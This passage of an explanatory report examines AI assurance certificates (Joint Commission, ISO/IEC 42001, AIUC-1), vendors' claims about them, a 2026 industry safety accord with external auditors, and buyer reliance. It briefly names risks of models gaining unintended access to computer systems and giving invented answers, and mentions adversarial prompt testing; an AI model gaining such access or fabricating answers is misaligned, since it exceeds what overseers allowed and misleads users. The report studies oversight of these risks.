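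The Joint Commission's certificate is the only mark discussed so far that the buyer of the AI holds. In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians, to write guidance on AI and develop a certification programme. CHAI published its detailed guides the week before the certificate's launch, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The Joint Commission issues the certificate, which is voluntary and, according to MedWrench, open to organisations it does not accredit.

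The law firm Hooper Lundy lists five areas that the certificate covers:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating AI for safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

The programme does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore use a model that performs poorly, though it should have a process for detecting the problem.

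This design could lead hospitals to check their models more. Many hospitals have not tested most of their models on their own patients, and a hospital that wants the certificate may have to start doing so, or at least show who is responsible for it. The certificate's effect will depend on whether assessors look at test results or only at the policy that requires tests. It is also unclear how long the certificate lasts, what it costs and what would cause the Joint Commission to withdraw it.

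In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its summary for patients says that the certification reviews how the network "manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training", which fits the scope well. The next point in the summary is that the network evaluates its AI tools for safety, performance and bias. A patient could easily read the two together and conclude that the Joint Commission had approved the tools. (The summary carries the label "AI generated".)

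### How sellers describe the certificates

Certified companies can also describe their certificates accurately. Genesys, a customer-service software company, says on its page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that its certificate shows it applies the standard's principles and controls for managing AI. Fin's guide says that AIUC-1 does not guarantee that an agent is safe, and tells buyers to read the report, not just the badge, and carry out their own risk assessment.

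Some firms that sell certification make broader claims for it. ISO Quality Services' *ISO 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* lists better "quality, reliability and performance of your AI systems" among the benefits. Better management may well lead to better products, but the certificate does not establish that it has. TQCSI's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* offers companies "Demonstrated due diligence". DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* makes the narrower claim that the certificate demonstrates a "commitment" to safe and ethical AI, although a commitment is hard for an auditor to measure.

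The boldest wording concerns AIUC-1. On its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards organisation BSI says certification helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Whether an agent is safe enough depends on where it is used and what it is allowed to do. In its own submission, AIUC leaves that decision to the institution deploying the agent, not the assessor.

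A buyer who consults a certifier's website to find out what a badge means may find a sales pitch aimed at vendors, although these few examples do not establish that certifiers generally exaggerate more than the companies they certify. UL Solutions' contract forbids customers from creating a misleading impression of UL's findings, so the contract's terms may be a better guide to a certificate than the advertising.

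### The auditors promised by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls on them, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all three. The controls should cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to computer systems.

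Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, so an auditor may start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

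Buyers may see little of what the auditors find. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to the board committee, and the published commitments do not include releasing them. A company could announce that it has an external auditor without disclosing what the auditor examined or found. Even a published audit would cover the developer's controls, not the many products that other companies build on its models.

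The commitment could still make the models safer, because a board that receives a critical report may act on it even if no customer reads it. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Illinois has gone further with a law that, according to ML Strategies, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of the most advanced models.

### Whether buyers accept the certificates in place of checks

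There is little evidence yet on how buyers use these certificates. DQS, a certification firm, claims that customers, regulators and supply-chain partners increasingly rely on ISO/IEC 42001, but gives no figures. Fin suggests that AIUC-1 can reduce friction in sales to large companies. The Cloud Security Alliance now lets certified vendors add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry, and says this will make a provider's agents easier to assess. All three organizations have an interest in the certificates being useful.

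Zeltser is more cautious. He thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 would be that buyers demand it, but he also gives reasons to get it even if they don't, which suggests that few buyers were insisting on it when he wrote. No published study seems to have recorded buyers dropping a questionnaire or test because a vendor held any of these certificates.

Buyers have the strongest reason to accept these certificates when they would otherwise check very little. Few cities could write thousands of hostile prompts and rerun them every three months. For the rest, AIUC-1 adds tests without replacing any the city would have run itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can also reasonably replace routine questions about whether a vendor has an AI policy, assesses risks and keeps records of its models.

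The risk is that buyers will also drop their own pilots. AIUC-1 may be more likely to cause this than a SOC 2 report because it is more relevant. It tests for invented answers, which buyers can see a security audit doesn't do, so they may think a pilot would repeat the same work. How much it would repeat depends on how closely the vendor's tests resemble the buyer's own use. For example, a summariser that handles ordinary customer emails well may still misread an adviser's abbreviations.

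The certificate's strictness also matters. In the university's first worked example, a mark had to keep out about two thirds of inadequate tools to replace a $100,000 check. AIUC does not appear to have published how many agents fail its tests or abandon the process, and even with those figures, buyers would not know how many bad agents pass.

Buyers can learn more from the audit report. Zeltser advises them to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the report covers an older model or leaves out a tool the buyer plans to use, the buyer knows what to test first.
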